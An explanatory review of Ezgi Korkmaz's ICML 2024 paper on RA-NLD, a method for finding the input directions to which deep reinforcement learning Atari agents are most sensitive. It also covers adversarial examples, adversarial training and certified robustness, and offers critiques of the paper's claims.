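# Ezgi Korkmaz's "Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning" (ICML 2024)

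## Deep reinforcement learning policies and small changes to their input

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Ezgi Korkmaz asks which small changes to a trained game-playing agent's input most disrupt its choice of move, and how consistent those changes are from one moment of play to the next. Korkmaz introduces an algorithm, RA-NLD, that condenses the changes into a single pattern, and applies it to agents that play Atari games. The main finding concerns adversarial training, which is meant to make agents robust. Korkmaz reports that agents trained this way still have sensitive patterns, though in different parts of the screen from those of ordinarily trained agents, and that their sensitivity fluctuates more from state to state.

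### How a network plays Pong

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, the state is the screen image, the actions are joystick moves that send the paddle up or down, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The first side to reach 21 wins, so the agent's final score, the sum of its rewards, lies between −21 and +21. Nobody tells the agent which move was right, so it has to learn from the rewards alone, and it may lose a point many frames after the mistake that caused the loss.

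A rule for choosing an action in each state is a policy. One way to get a good policy is to learn action values, also called Q-values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays well from then on, with a discount factor γ, a number below 1, making later rewards count for less. The best possible action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

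Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best next action. Training reduces the difference between the estimate on the left and the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

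Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to produce these estimates directly from the screen. They called the design a deep Q-network, or DQN, and the agents in Korkmaz's experiments are based on it. Each frame is reduced to an 84 × 84 grid of grey levels. The network receives the last four frames together, 28,224 numbers in all, because a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. It passes these numbers through layers of small image filters and then a general-purpose layer, and outputs one action value for each legal joystick move. The agent takes the move with the highest value. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, adds that DQN used the same architecture and training procedure for every game, although a network trained on one game could not play another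 well.

Small changes to the input can cause errors at the last step, when the policy takes the action with the highest value. Suppose in some state the network assigns 0.82 to "up" and 0.80 to "down". The action gap, the difference between the best and second-best values, is 0.02. Any change to the picture that raises "down" relative to "up" by more than that will move the paddle down instead of up, even if the picture looks almost the same.

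### Adversarial perturbations and non-robust features

Researchers first noticed in image classifiers that invisible changes can do this. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly, searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, and always found one that was hard to see. When they altered randomly chosen photographs in this way, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labeled them all as ostriches. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations. Random noise has far less effect. Noise that made handwritten digits barely readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left none.

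*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why the direction of a small change matters so much more than its size. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, then raising every pixel with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε increases the score by εmn, because every shift increases it. A Pong input has 28,224 numbers, so with ε at 1/255, the finest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, the score rises by about 111 times the average weight size. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are all equally large, the typical total change from random shifts is smaller by a factor of √n, which is 168 here.

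Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's error changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran a search. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint pattern could mislead a classifier when added to most natural images. This is the closest precedent for Korkmaz's interest in directions that many states share.

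Game-playing policies have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked agents trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. In many cases, a shift of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. In one Pong example, the agent picks a good move on the original frame but misses the ball and loses the point after a perturbation so small that it disappears when the image is stored in 8 bits. When the attack could instead change a few pixels by a lot, the best perturbation was to draw a fake ball below the real one. Kos and Song independently presented similar conclusions at the same workshop in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017).

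These results show that the network has this weakness, but they don't show what it is responding to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that it responds to real information. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label y (+1 or −1), meaning that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if this correlation stays positive after an adversary makes the worst change it is allowed. If the change removes or reverses the correlation, the feature is non-robust.

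To test the idea, they took a training image, say of a dog, perturbed it until a standard network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. Only the perturbations connected the training images with their new labels, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the class.

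Non-robust features are not the only proposed explanation for adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples can have other causes, and Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say the field has no consensus. They propose superposition, in which networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, and an attacker can combine many small interferences into a large one. Korkmaz works within the non-robust-feature account and uses its vocabulary throughout.

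### What adversarial training tries to do

The obvious remedy is to train the network on attacked inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) described this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the most damaging permitted change to each input, and the outer problem is to adjust the network to reduce its error on those worst cases. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut one digit classifier's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on inputs with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error above 86%.

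Carrying this over to reinforcement learning was harder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found that mixing attacked frames into training mostly failed. A Pong agent trained that way scored only 10.1 in normal play and still lost every point under attack. Their alternative, SA-DQN, penalises the network whenever a small input change could make another action rank above the one it ranks highest on the original input. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 1/255, the standard agent's score fell from +21 to −21, while the SA-DQN agent's score stayed at +21. People call such training "certified" when it comes with a provable bound on the effect of any permitted perturbation.

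In a very simple setting, adversarial training does remove non-robust features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to compress and rebuild 100 input features, 30 of them strong and 70 faint. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 faint ones at every setting tested, including two at which standard training dropped none. But Elimadi made the features non-robust by making them faint, so the robust and non-robust features were cleanly separable from the start. Korkmaz's results suggest that the pixels of an Atari game do not divide so neatly.

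### The 2022 paper on shared directions

The ICML paper's direct predecessor is Korkmaz (2022), *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment; here each game is one.) It starts from the difficulty of telling whether a perturbation has harmed an agent's play. Image classifiers do not have this difficulty because each picture has a correct label. In Pong, no correct move is recorded for each state, and a perturbation that changes the agent's move may do no harm, since the paddle can start moving a frame late and still meet the ball.

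Korkmaz defined sensitivity by lost reward. A direction v, a fixed pattern of pixel changes, is a high-sensitivity direction for a policy if adding a small multiple of it to the states the agent observes sharply lowers the expected total reward, while adding a random pattern of the same size barely changes it. The second condition excludes cases where the policy would also fail under ordinary noise.

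Korkmaz proved that pushing the input in a particular direction can make a simple linear policy choose bad actions. In this policy, each action has its own vector of weights, and the agent takes the action whose weights best match the state. If one action is bad in many important states, pushing the input along that action's weights makes the agent choose it everywhere. A random vector does almost nothing, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The proof does not cover deep networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

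The experiments used agents trained with Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on six Atari games, and averaged results over ten episodes. Korkmaz picked a random state from one episode and computed a small perturbation that made the agent choose a different action. Korkmaz then rescaled the perturbation to a fixed size and added it to every state of another episode. The impact is 0 if the agent scored as usual and 1 if it did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action every time. In Pong, the perturbation direction computed from one state had an impact of 1.0, compared with 0.045 for random noise of equal size. Whatever the perturbation exploited in that state was evidently present in the rest of the game too.

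Korkmaz also computed directions in one game and applied them in another. It is surprising that this works at all, since a network trained on one game cannot play a different one, but in Pong it worked almost completely, with impacts around 0.95. The evidence that games share directions is weaker elsewhere, because the results depend on how the direction is computed. With the Carlini–Wagner method, a standard way of finding minimal perturbations, directions from another game did no more damage than random noise in three of the six games (BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot). With a variant that favours changing fewer pixels, the impact in those three games ranged from 0.31 to 0.99.

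Korkmaz further argues that these directions are non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because the perturbations often push the agent towards one particular action, as a feature that indicated that action would. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the altered choices went to a single action, but in TimePilot under 19% did. This evidence is suggestive, but the paper has no counterpart to the relabelling experiment, in which training on the patterns alone showed that they carry usable information.

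The 2022 paper also tested directions from standard agents on adversarially trained ones, and they did serious damage, with an impact of up to 1.0 in Pong. This need not contradict the perfect score Zhang and colleagues reported, because Korkmaz limited the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, so some pixels could change by more than the training protects against. Korkmaz concluded that the two kinds of agent share the same high-sensitivity directions, which seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that their sensitive patterns lie in different places. Both experimental results can be right, since a direction taken from one agent may harm another without being the one to which that other agent is most sensitive. But if the 2024 result holds, the 2022 conclusion is worded too strongly.

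Checking a new agent with the 2022 framework is laborious. Someone has to choose a state and an attack, then play through episodes with the perturbation and with matching noise, and another state or attack might still give a different result. In the ICML paper, Korkmaz calls for diagnostic methods that find a policy's sensitivities automatically, "without requiring extensive research effort for each new instance". The questions for such a method are how to analyse the reasons behind a policy's decisions, how its unstable directions relate to one another across the screen and over time, how they change under attack or when the game's appearance shifts, and whether certified adversarial training removes them. RA-NLD addresses these questions by collecting a sensitive direction from every state the agent visits, whereas the earlier work relied on one state picked at random.

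## How the method finds a policy's most sensitive direction

RA-NLD (Robustness Analysis via Non-Lipschitz Directions) leaves the trained network unchanged. Korkmaz lets the agent play, for ten episodes in the Atari experiments, and computes one gradient for each state it visits. Computing these gradients requires access to the network's weights.

### The sensitive direction in one state

In 2022 Korkmaz had defined sensitivity by lost reward, which can only be measured by playing on. The 2024 definition needs only the action values in a single state. Let s be the state, w a pattern of pixel changes of length 1 (the squares of its entries add up to 1), and ε a small number that sets the size of the change. The altered state is ŝ = s + εw. Write a\*(s) for the action the policy prefers in the original state. Definition 3.1 calls v an ε-non-Lipschitz direction if, of all patterns w of length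 1, it makes this difference largest:

max Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*(s))

The first term is the highest action value in the altered state, and the second is the value in that state of the action the policy preferred before the change. In the Pong state, "up" had a value of 0.82 and "down" had 0.80. If a perturbation changes these values to 0.79 and 0.84, the difference between the terms is 0.05, so by the network's estimate "up" is now 0.05 worse than "down". If "up" still has the highest value, the difference is zero.

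Finding the best w directly would mean searching a space of 28,224 dimensions, so Korkmaz substitutes a smooth quantity with a gradient that is easy to compute. The softmax function first turns the action values into probabilities:

π(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/T)

The sum runs over all actions a′. The number T, called the temperature, sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best action, and a T near zero gives it almost everything. Next comes the cross-entropy between the agent's choice in s and the probabilities in a nearby state s′:

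J(s, s′) = −log π(s′, a\*(s))

J is low when the original action has a high probability and rises as that probability falls. It equals log Σ exp(Q(s′, a)/T) − Q(s′, a\*(s))/T. When T is small, the largest term dominates the sum, so J is close to the difference in Definition 3.1 divided by T.

The algorithm then takes the gradient of J with respect to s′ at s′ = s. This gradient has one entry for each input number and points in the direction in which J rises fastest, so it serves as the state's sensitive direction. Huang and colleagues had used the same cross-entropy in their attacks.

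### From many states to one pattern

Call the gradient in the i-th state gᵢ. For a set S of n states, Definition 3.2 takes the principal non-Lipschitz direction G_S to be the pattern z of length 1 that maximises

(1/n) · Σ ⟨z, gᵢ⟩²

The inner product ⟨z, gᵢ⟩ multiplies the two patterns entry by entry and adds the results, which measures how far gᵢ points along z. Squaring it makes positive and negative values count equally. Otherwise, a state where brightening a patch of the screen weakens the agent's choice would cancel a state where darkening the same patch weakens it.

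Proposition 3.3 turns this maximisation into a standard calculation. The outer product of a gradient g with itself, g gᵀ, is a square table whose entry in row j and column k is the j-th entry of g times the k-th. The matrix L(S) is the average of these tables over all n states. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The proposition states that G_S is the eigenvector of L(S) with the largest eigenvalue.

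Since ⟨z, g⟩² equals zᵀg gᵀz, averaging over the states gives zᵀL(S)z, and G_S is the unit vector z that maximizes this. L(S) is symmetric, so its eigenvectors can be chosen to be perpendicular unit vectors, and any z of length 1 is a combination of them with coefficients cₖ whose squares add up to 1. Then zᵀL(S)z = Σ λₖcₖ², where the λₖ are the eigenvalues. This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it is largest when all the weight is on the largest one, which makes G_S an eigenvector with that eigenvalue.

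RA-NLD is principal component analysis without the usual first step of subtracting the mean, so a gradient component that is the same in every state counts in full. Algorithm 1 adds up the gradients' outer products as the agent plays and returns the top eigenvector of the total. It doesn't divide the total by n, which affects the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors.

Korkmaz describes the result as an analysis across time and space. Time refers to the states in an episode, which are summed over, and space refers to the pixel positions, which index the rows and columns of the matrix. An off-diagonal entry is large in magnitude when two pixels matter in the same states and the signs of their gradients consistently agree or consistently differ. The order of the states does not affect the sum, so shuffling the frames of an episode would leave G_S unchanged.

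G_S has one number for each input position, so it can be drawn as a picture of the screen. In Pong, the picture highlights the strip where the agent's paddle moves up and down, with positive values in the middle of the strip and negative values along its edge. The paper writes the output as G(i, j), indexed by row and column but not by frame, and does not explain how the four stacked frames become one image.

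### An example with two pixels

Suppose the screen had only two pixels and the agent met three states, with gradients (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1). Only the first pixel matters in the first state, both pixels matter in the second state, and only the second pixel matters in the third.

| State | Gradient | Outer product | Squared projection on G_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | [[4, 0], [0, 0]] | 3.66 |
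| 2 | (2, 1) | [[4, 2], [2, 1]] | 4.86 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | 0.08 |
| Total | | [[8, 2], [2, 2]] | 8.61 |

The summed matrix has eigenvalues of about 8.61 and 1.39. The eigenvector for the larger one is G_S, about (0.96, 0.29), so the pattern that best fits all three states mostly changes the first pixel and slightly changes the second in the same direction. This pattern captures 86% of the three gradients' total squared length of 10, but very little of the third state's gradient.

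G_S is a better summary when that percentage is higher. If the two eigenvalues had been nearly equal, one pattern would have captured only about half, and a slightly different set of states could have produced a very different G_S. The paper does not report the percentage for the Atari agents.

The vector (−0.96, −0.29) would work equally well, because squaring removes the sign. G_S is therefore an axis, and the software that computes the eigenvector determines which end is positive. In this example, moving the input towards (0.96, 0.29) weakens the agent's choice in all three states, and moving it the other way strengthens the choice. An attacker would have to find out which direction weakens it. The relative signs within one picture do carry information. In Pong, the middle and the edge of the paddle's strip have opposite signs, and this remains true if every sign in the picture is flipped.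 Korkmaz notes that compressing the game's images yields a similar picture "with the signs reversed", but this reversal has no meaning because the overall sign is arbitrary.

### What makes a state count for more

The paper does not analyse what the length of a gradient depends on, but differentiating J shows it:

∇J = (1/T) · Σ π(s, a) · [∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q(s, a\*)]

The sum runs over every action except the chosen one, a\*. Each other action contributes the pattern of pixel changes that raises its value relative to the chosen action's, weighted by its softmax probability. So a gradient can be large because the action values respond strongly to the pixels or because they are already close together.

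With two actions and T = 1, the lower-valued action has a probability of 0.475 if its value is 0.1 below the other's, and 0.119 if it is 2 below. If the action values respond to the pixels in exactly the same way in both states, the gradient is four times as long in the state with the smaller gap. Its outer product is then about 16 times as large and contributes that much more to L(S).

A factor of that size can determine which direction the method finds. Suppose the action gap in the third state of the two-pixel example shrinks from 2 to 0.1 while everything else stays the same. The gradient grows from (0, 1) to about (0, 4), the summed matrix becomes [[8, 2], [2, 17]], and G_S changes from (0.96, 0.29) to about (0.21, 0.98). The second pixel now dominates G_S, although both pixels affect the action values as they did before.

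Giving close calls more weight makes sense because a smaller perturbation is enough to reverse them, which is also why Definition 3.1 depends on the action gap. But many calls are close because the choice doesn't matter. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the network design that Korkmaz's agents use. In the car-racing game Enduro, moving left or right matters only when a collision is near. On an empty road the action gap should be tiny, and a perturbation that changes the agent's move there does no harm. The 2022 definition would have ignored such a state, whereas RA-NLD can give it more weight than a state where the right move is vital.

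The amount of distortion in G_S depends on how widely the action gaps vary. Wang and colleagues found that a trained agent's action gap in the game Seaquest averaged roughly 0.04, while its state value averaged about 15. If every gap were that small, the other actions would all have nearly the same probability as the chosen one, and the weighting would hardly matter. Korkmaz doesn't report action gaps for the four games in the paper, which are BankHeist, Freeway, Pong and RoadRunner.

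Korkmaz justifies J on the ground that it approaches the difference in Definition 3.1 as the temperature T gets smaller. This is correct, but the approximation is poor at higher temperatures. In the Pong state with altered values 0.79 and 0.84, the difference is 0.05. At T = 0.01, J is 5.007, almost exactly 0.05 divided by 0.01. At T = 1, J is 0.72, far from 0.05.

But the algorithm uses the gradient of J at the original state, and as T approaches zero, that gradient vanishes everywhere except at ties. At T = 0.01, the factor that multiplies the difference between the two value gradients is 0.0045 for a gap of 0.1, and about 10⁻⁸⁵ for a gap of 2, which rounds to zero in single precision. Huang and colleagues had noticed that a policy which always takes the top action has a zero gradient for almost all inputs, and they set the temperature to 1 to avoid this. The softmax in Algorithm 1 has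 no T, which is equivalent to setting T = 1.

The theory calls for a low temperature, but the computation requires a higher one. This matters little when there are only two actions, because temperature then changes the gradient's length but not the line it points along. With more actions, temperature also changes the direction. At a low temperature, the gradient mainly reflects the second-best action. At T = 1, if an agent has 18 nearly equal action values, the gradient weights the 17 alternatives about equally, and their average may not be the easiest direction in which to change the agent's action.

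Definition 3.1 picks out no direction if ε is too small for any perturbation to change the preferred action, because the difference is then zero for every w. The gradient of J is usually nonzero even in that case. RA-NLD is therefore better understood as measuring how fast the agent's preference weakens than as computing the direction in Definition 3.1 exactly.

### What "non-Lipschitz" means here

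A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some fixed number K, moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K times d. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes this as a measure of how sensitive a network's outputs are, in the worst case, to small input changes. Taken literally, a non-Lipschitz direction would be one along which no such K exists.

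These networks do have a finite Lipschitz constant. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) gives the argument for standard policy and value networks. Each layer has a finite constant under mild conditions, and the product of these constants bounds the constant of the whole network. A DQN is also a chain of linear filters and simple activation functions, so its action values are Lipschitz. Only the final choice of action changes abruptly, when two action values cross. Korkmaz's term is best read as a name for a direction of steep change, and the 2024 paper does not prove that the networks lack a Lipschitz bound.

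Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound that would be a poor substitute for RA-NLD. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) points out that this bound can be loose compared with a policy's true sensitivity. The bound also gives no direction, and it covers every possible input, while RA-NLD is computed from the states the agent visits.

### How this differs from a saliency map

The pictures of G_S resemble saliency maps, heatmaps that show which parts of a frame influenced a network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made such maps by blurring one small region of a frame at a time and measuring how much the policy's outputs changed. As their Pong agent lined up a winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the shot, the map centred on the ball. This kind of map shows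 what the agent attends to in a given frame, whereas RA-NLD looks for the joint change to the pixels that would most weaken the agent's choices over ten episodes. Because RA-NLD sums over those episodes, its result would not show attention shifting from paddle to ball.

RA-NLD and saliency maps also differ in which influences they measure. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, warn that a value-based agent's outputs mix the value of the state with the value of each action, so a saliency map may highlight something that affects the agent's prospects but not its move. In Enduro, Wang and colleagues found that the part of their network that estimates the state's value responded to the horizon and the score, while the part that compares actions responded mainly to cars directly ahead. RA-NLD avoids this ambiguity because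 the formula for its gradient contains only differences between action values, so anything that raises all the action values equally cancels out.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) used an earlier method that is closer to saliency maps. It set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded either the loss in action value or the cross-entropy. This takes 7,056 trials per state on an 84 × 84 screen, and it can't measure the effect of pixels that are already black. It also misses the main feature of adversarial perturbations, which is that they combine thousands of changes that are each harmless alone. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass through the network and covers all the pixels together.

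Using raw gradients makes the picture harder to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues preferred blurring because a gradient can point to changes that lack physical meaning and move the image away from anything the game could display. This matters for Korkmaz's further claim that the pictures help explain the reasoning behind an agent's decisions, but not for finding adversarial weaknesses, since adversarial perturbations are changes of this kind.

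Even ordinary saliency maps have a weak record as explanations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps and found that only three came with more direct experimental evidence. They then tested a popular claim, that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. A saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel, but when they mirrored the brick pattern, the highlight did not move with the tunnel. Any claim that the bright strip around the paddle in Korkmaz's Pong picture shows what the agent is watching would need a similar test.

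## What adversarial training changes, compared with standard training

### The two agents

Korkmaz compares two kinds of agent in the ICML paper. The standard agent is a Double DQN with the dueling network of Wang and colleagues. DQN tends to overestimate action values because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. Double DQN reduces the problem by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. The adversarially trained agent, SA-DDQN, is the same design trained with an extra penalty, which Zhang and colleagues introduced. For each state s in a training batch, the penalty is the largest value of

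Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*(s))

over all permitted images ŝ and all actions a other than a\*(s). The permitted images are those that differ from s by at most 1/255 in each pixel. The formula resembles the difference in Definition 3.1, but it leaves the preferred action out of the maximum, so it can be negative. A negative value means that the preferred action stays ahead under every permitted change.

In Zhang and colleagues' version, the penalty cannot fall below −c, where c is a small positive constant. Once the preferred action leads by c on every permitted image, widening the lead does not reduce the penalty further. Korkmaz's 2024 formula leaves out this floor, which matters for the theory in the 2026 paper.

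Checking every permitted image is impossible, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the maximum in two ways. Gradient search finds a damaging image but may miss the worst one. Convex relaxation computes an upper bound on how much any other action's value could exceed the chosen action's. If that bound is below zero, no permitted change to the image can alter the action. For agents trained with convex relaxation, they could certify every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, but they could certify none for agents trained with gradient search. Korkmaz calls the adversarially trained agents certified but does not specify which of the two methods was used to train them.

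### Where the sensitivity goes

Korkmaz reports that in adversarially trained agents, the principal direction G_S is concentrated in small areas of the screen, away from the areas that stand out for standard agents. Korkmaz also compares the Fourier spectrum of G_S, which describes it as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradual ones (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). For adversarially trained agents, the large entries in the spectrum are spread more evenly, and the spectrum stretches along the other axis from the standard agent's.

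These two findings overlap. A picture with a single bright pixel has a flat spectrum, and a narrow vertical strip has a spectrum that stretches horizontally. If G_S becomes more concentrated and its shape turns, its spectrum will spread out and turn too.

Third, in RoadRunner and Freeway, the squared length of the gradient varies much more from state to state over time for the adversarially trained agent, while the standard agent's stays closer to its average. Korkmaz also plots Pong but makes no such claim for it. The plotted gradients are "standardized", but the paper doesn't define the term. If this means dividing by each agent's own average, an agent could have a spikier curve and still be less sensitive in almost every state.

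The idea that adversarial training relocates sensitivity goes back to *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021). Korkmaz computed minimal Carlini–Wagner perturbations for standard and adversarially trained agents in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, and found that those for SA-DDQN were concentrated at lower frequencies. Korkmaz also scored how widely sensitivity spread across the paper's pixel-by-pixel maps of lost action value, where a map with k equally sensitive pixels and zeros elsewhere scores √k. Under adversarial training, the score fell from 49.8 to 2.0 in Pong, equivalent to going from about 2,500 equally sensitive pixels to about 4. It also fell in the other three games, though less sharply in Freeway, from 53.7 to 20.5.

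The 2024 paper adds the comparison over time. Its description of the patterns as "disjoint" is hard to reconcile with one of the earlier results. In BankHeist, the 2021 maps showed a similar pattern around the fuel gauge for both the standard and the adversarially trained agent, and Korkmaz concluded that some of the sensitivity had survived adversarial training.

### How well the pictures support "disjoint"

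Korkmaz bases the description "disjoint" on visual inspection of the images. Her feature correlation quotient could test it, since it measures the share of one set of states' peak sensitivity that another set's principal direction captures. The paper uses the quotient to compare runs of the standard agent under different conditions, but not to compare a standard agent with an adversarially trained one.

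The paper does not compare two standard agents trained from different random weights, so it's unclear how much of the displacement comes from adversarial training and how much from training a second network. Two runs of the same standard Pong agent, with nothing altered, have a quotient of only 0.49, so some displacement would appear in Pong without any change in training. Two separately trained standard agents might differ even more.

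The adversarially trained agents may also differ from the standard ones in their inputs. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a paper on attacking reinforcement learning agents, notes that the original SA-DQN agents received a single frame instead of the usual four. If all of Korkmaz's agents did too, that would explain why G_S has no frame index. If only the adversarially trained ones did, differences between the two groups could come from the input as well as the training.

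The 2024 paper does not test how much reward an agent loses when its input is moved along G_S. The 2022 paper included this test for its own directions, using random noise as a control. Without such a test, the pictures show where the agent's preference weakens fastest, but not whether anyone could use the pattern to reduce its reward.

### Rewards under attack

Defenders of adversarial training can cite its game scores. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on the same four games as Korkmaz. Each cell below gives the average score in normal play, then the score when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255.

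| Agent | Pong | BankHeist | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21 → −21 | 1,317 → 22 | 33.9 → 0 | 41,492 → 0 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 21 → 21 | 1,249 → 966 | 33.6 → 23.4 | 33,380 → 20,482 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 21 → 21 | 1,236 → 1,232 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 46,372 → 44,960 |
| CAR-DQN, gradient search | 21 → 21 | 1,307 → 1,243 | 34.0 → 33.7 | 49,700 → 43,286 |

Under attack, standard agents' scores collapse in every game, while adversarially trained agents keep most or all of their score. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduced a stronger attack and still found robust Atari agents much harder to attack than standard ones.

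Korkmaz's gradient plots don't refute the certificates, because a certificate can hold even where gradients are steep. It depends on whether the preferred action's lead in value is larger than the most that a permitted change to the input can take away. Multiplying all of a network's action values by ten makes their gradients ten times steeper, but it also makes the lead ten times larger, so no decision changes.

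Korkmaz makes a more direct challenge in the 2021 paper, reporting perturbations below 1/255 per pixel that changed SA-DDQN's preferred action. This is unsurprising in RoadRunner, where Zhang and colleagues could certify fewer than half of the actions. In Freeway they certified all of them, and a valid certificate would rule out such a change, so Korkmaz presumably tested a different agent, perhaps one trained by gradient search. A changed action does not necessarily reduce the reward.

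Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, avoid the label "certified defense" because such training cannot provide certificates for data the agent has not yet seen. Their method, RADIAL, computes the lowest and highest value each action could take under any permitted change. If another action's highest value exceeds the chosen action's lowest, training penalises the overlap, multiplied by the difference between the two actions' ordinary values. Overlap between two nearly equal actions therefore adds only a small penalty, which makes sense because switching between them does little harm. In Li and colleagues' tests, RADIAL scored 1,342 in BankHeist with or without the attack.

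CAR-DQN is Li and colleagues' own method, which Korkmaz calls Optimal Robust Policy. They argue that if small changes to an image never change which action is truly best, the best policy for normal play is also the best policy under attack. They assume this condition holds in every state, arguing that exceptions are very rare. They attribute the fragility of standard agents to ordinary training, which makes the error in the action values small on average. They construct an environment in which a value function can be arbitrarily accurate on average and still have a damaging perturbation near almost every state. For each past action, CAR-DQN instead looks for the permitted version of the image on which the network's estimate is furthest from the usual training target, and gives the largest of these errors the most weight. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity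 Measurement Error* (2025) extends the approach to PPO, an algorithm that trains the policy directly.

### Changes larger than the training allows for

Li and colleagues cite Korkmaz's (2023) finding that robust agents remain vulnerable to other kinds of change, but their main experiments use only changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, which reports that finding, alters the screen in ordinary ways, such as blurring or brightening it, and measures the impact on the score, where 0 again means no loss and 1 means total collapse.

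The paper's main table does not show that adversarial training makes things worse. Korkmaz had chosen the size of each change for its effect on standard agents and used the same sizes for the others, so nearly every entry for every agent is close to 1. The biggest exception favours adversarial training: blurring BankHeist had an impact of 0.983 on the standard agent and 0.003 on SA-DDQN. (RADIAL did no better than the standard agent, at 0.985.)

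Varying the size of the change gives stronger evidence. Brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but barely affected the standard agent's. If these are grey levels out of 255, as settings elsewhere in the paper suggest, even the smallest shift is about three times what the training protects against, so the results don't contradict the certificates. But a person would hardly notice a shift of three grey levels, and an agent that fails under it is not robust in any everyday sense. The result also fits the 2021 finding about frequencies, since a uniform change in brightness has the lowest possible frequency.

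Korkmaz's 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, revisits the 2022 experiments that applied a perturbation from a standard agent to an adversarially trained one. The perturbation's impact was 1.0 in Pong, compared with 0.019 for Gaussian noise. It was 0.758 against 0.061 in BankHeist, and 0.397 against 0.023 in RoadRunner. These perturbations clearly exploit something that noise doesn't, and an attacker could use them without access to the target network. However, the table has no results for standard agents, so it can't show which kind of agent is more vulnerable. Korkmaz also says that the results repeat earlier ones, so they are not new evidence.

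### What happens to the action values

Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, examines action values rather than the input. Korkmaz argues that adversarial training corrupts the "counterfactual" values, which are the values of the actions the agent doesn't take.

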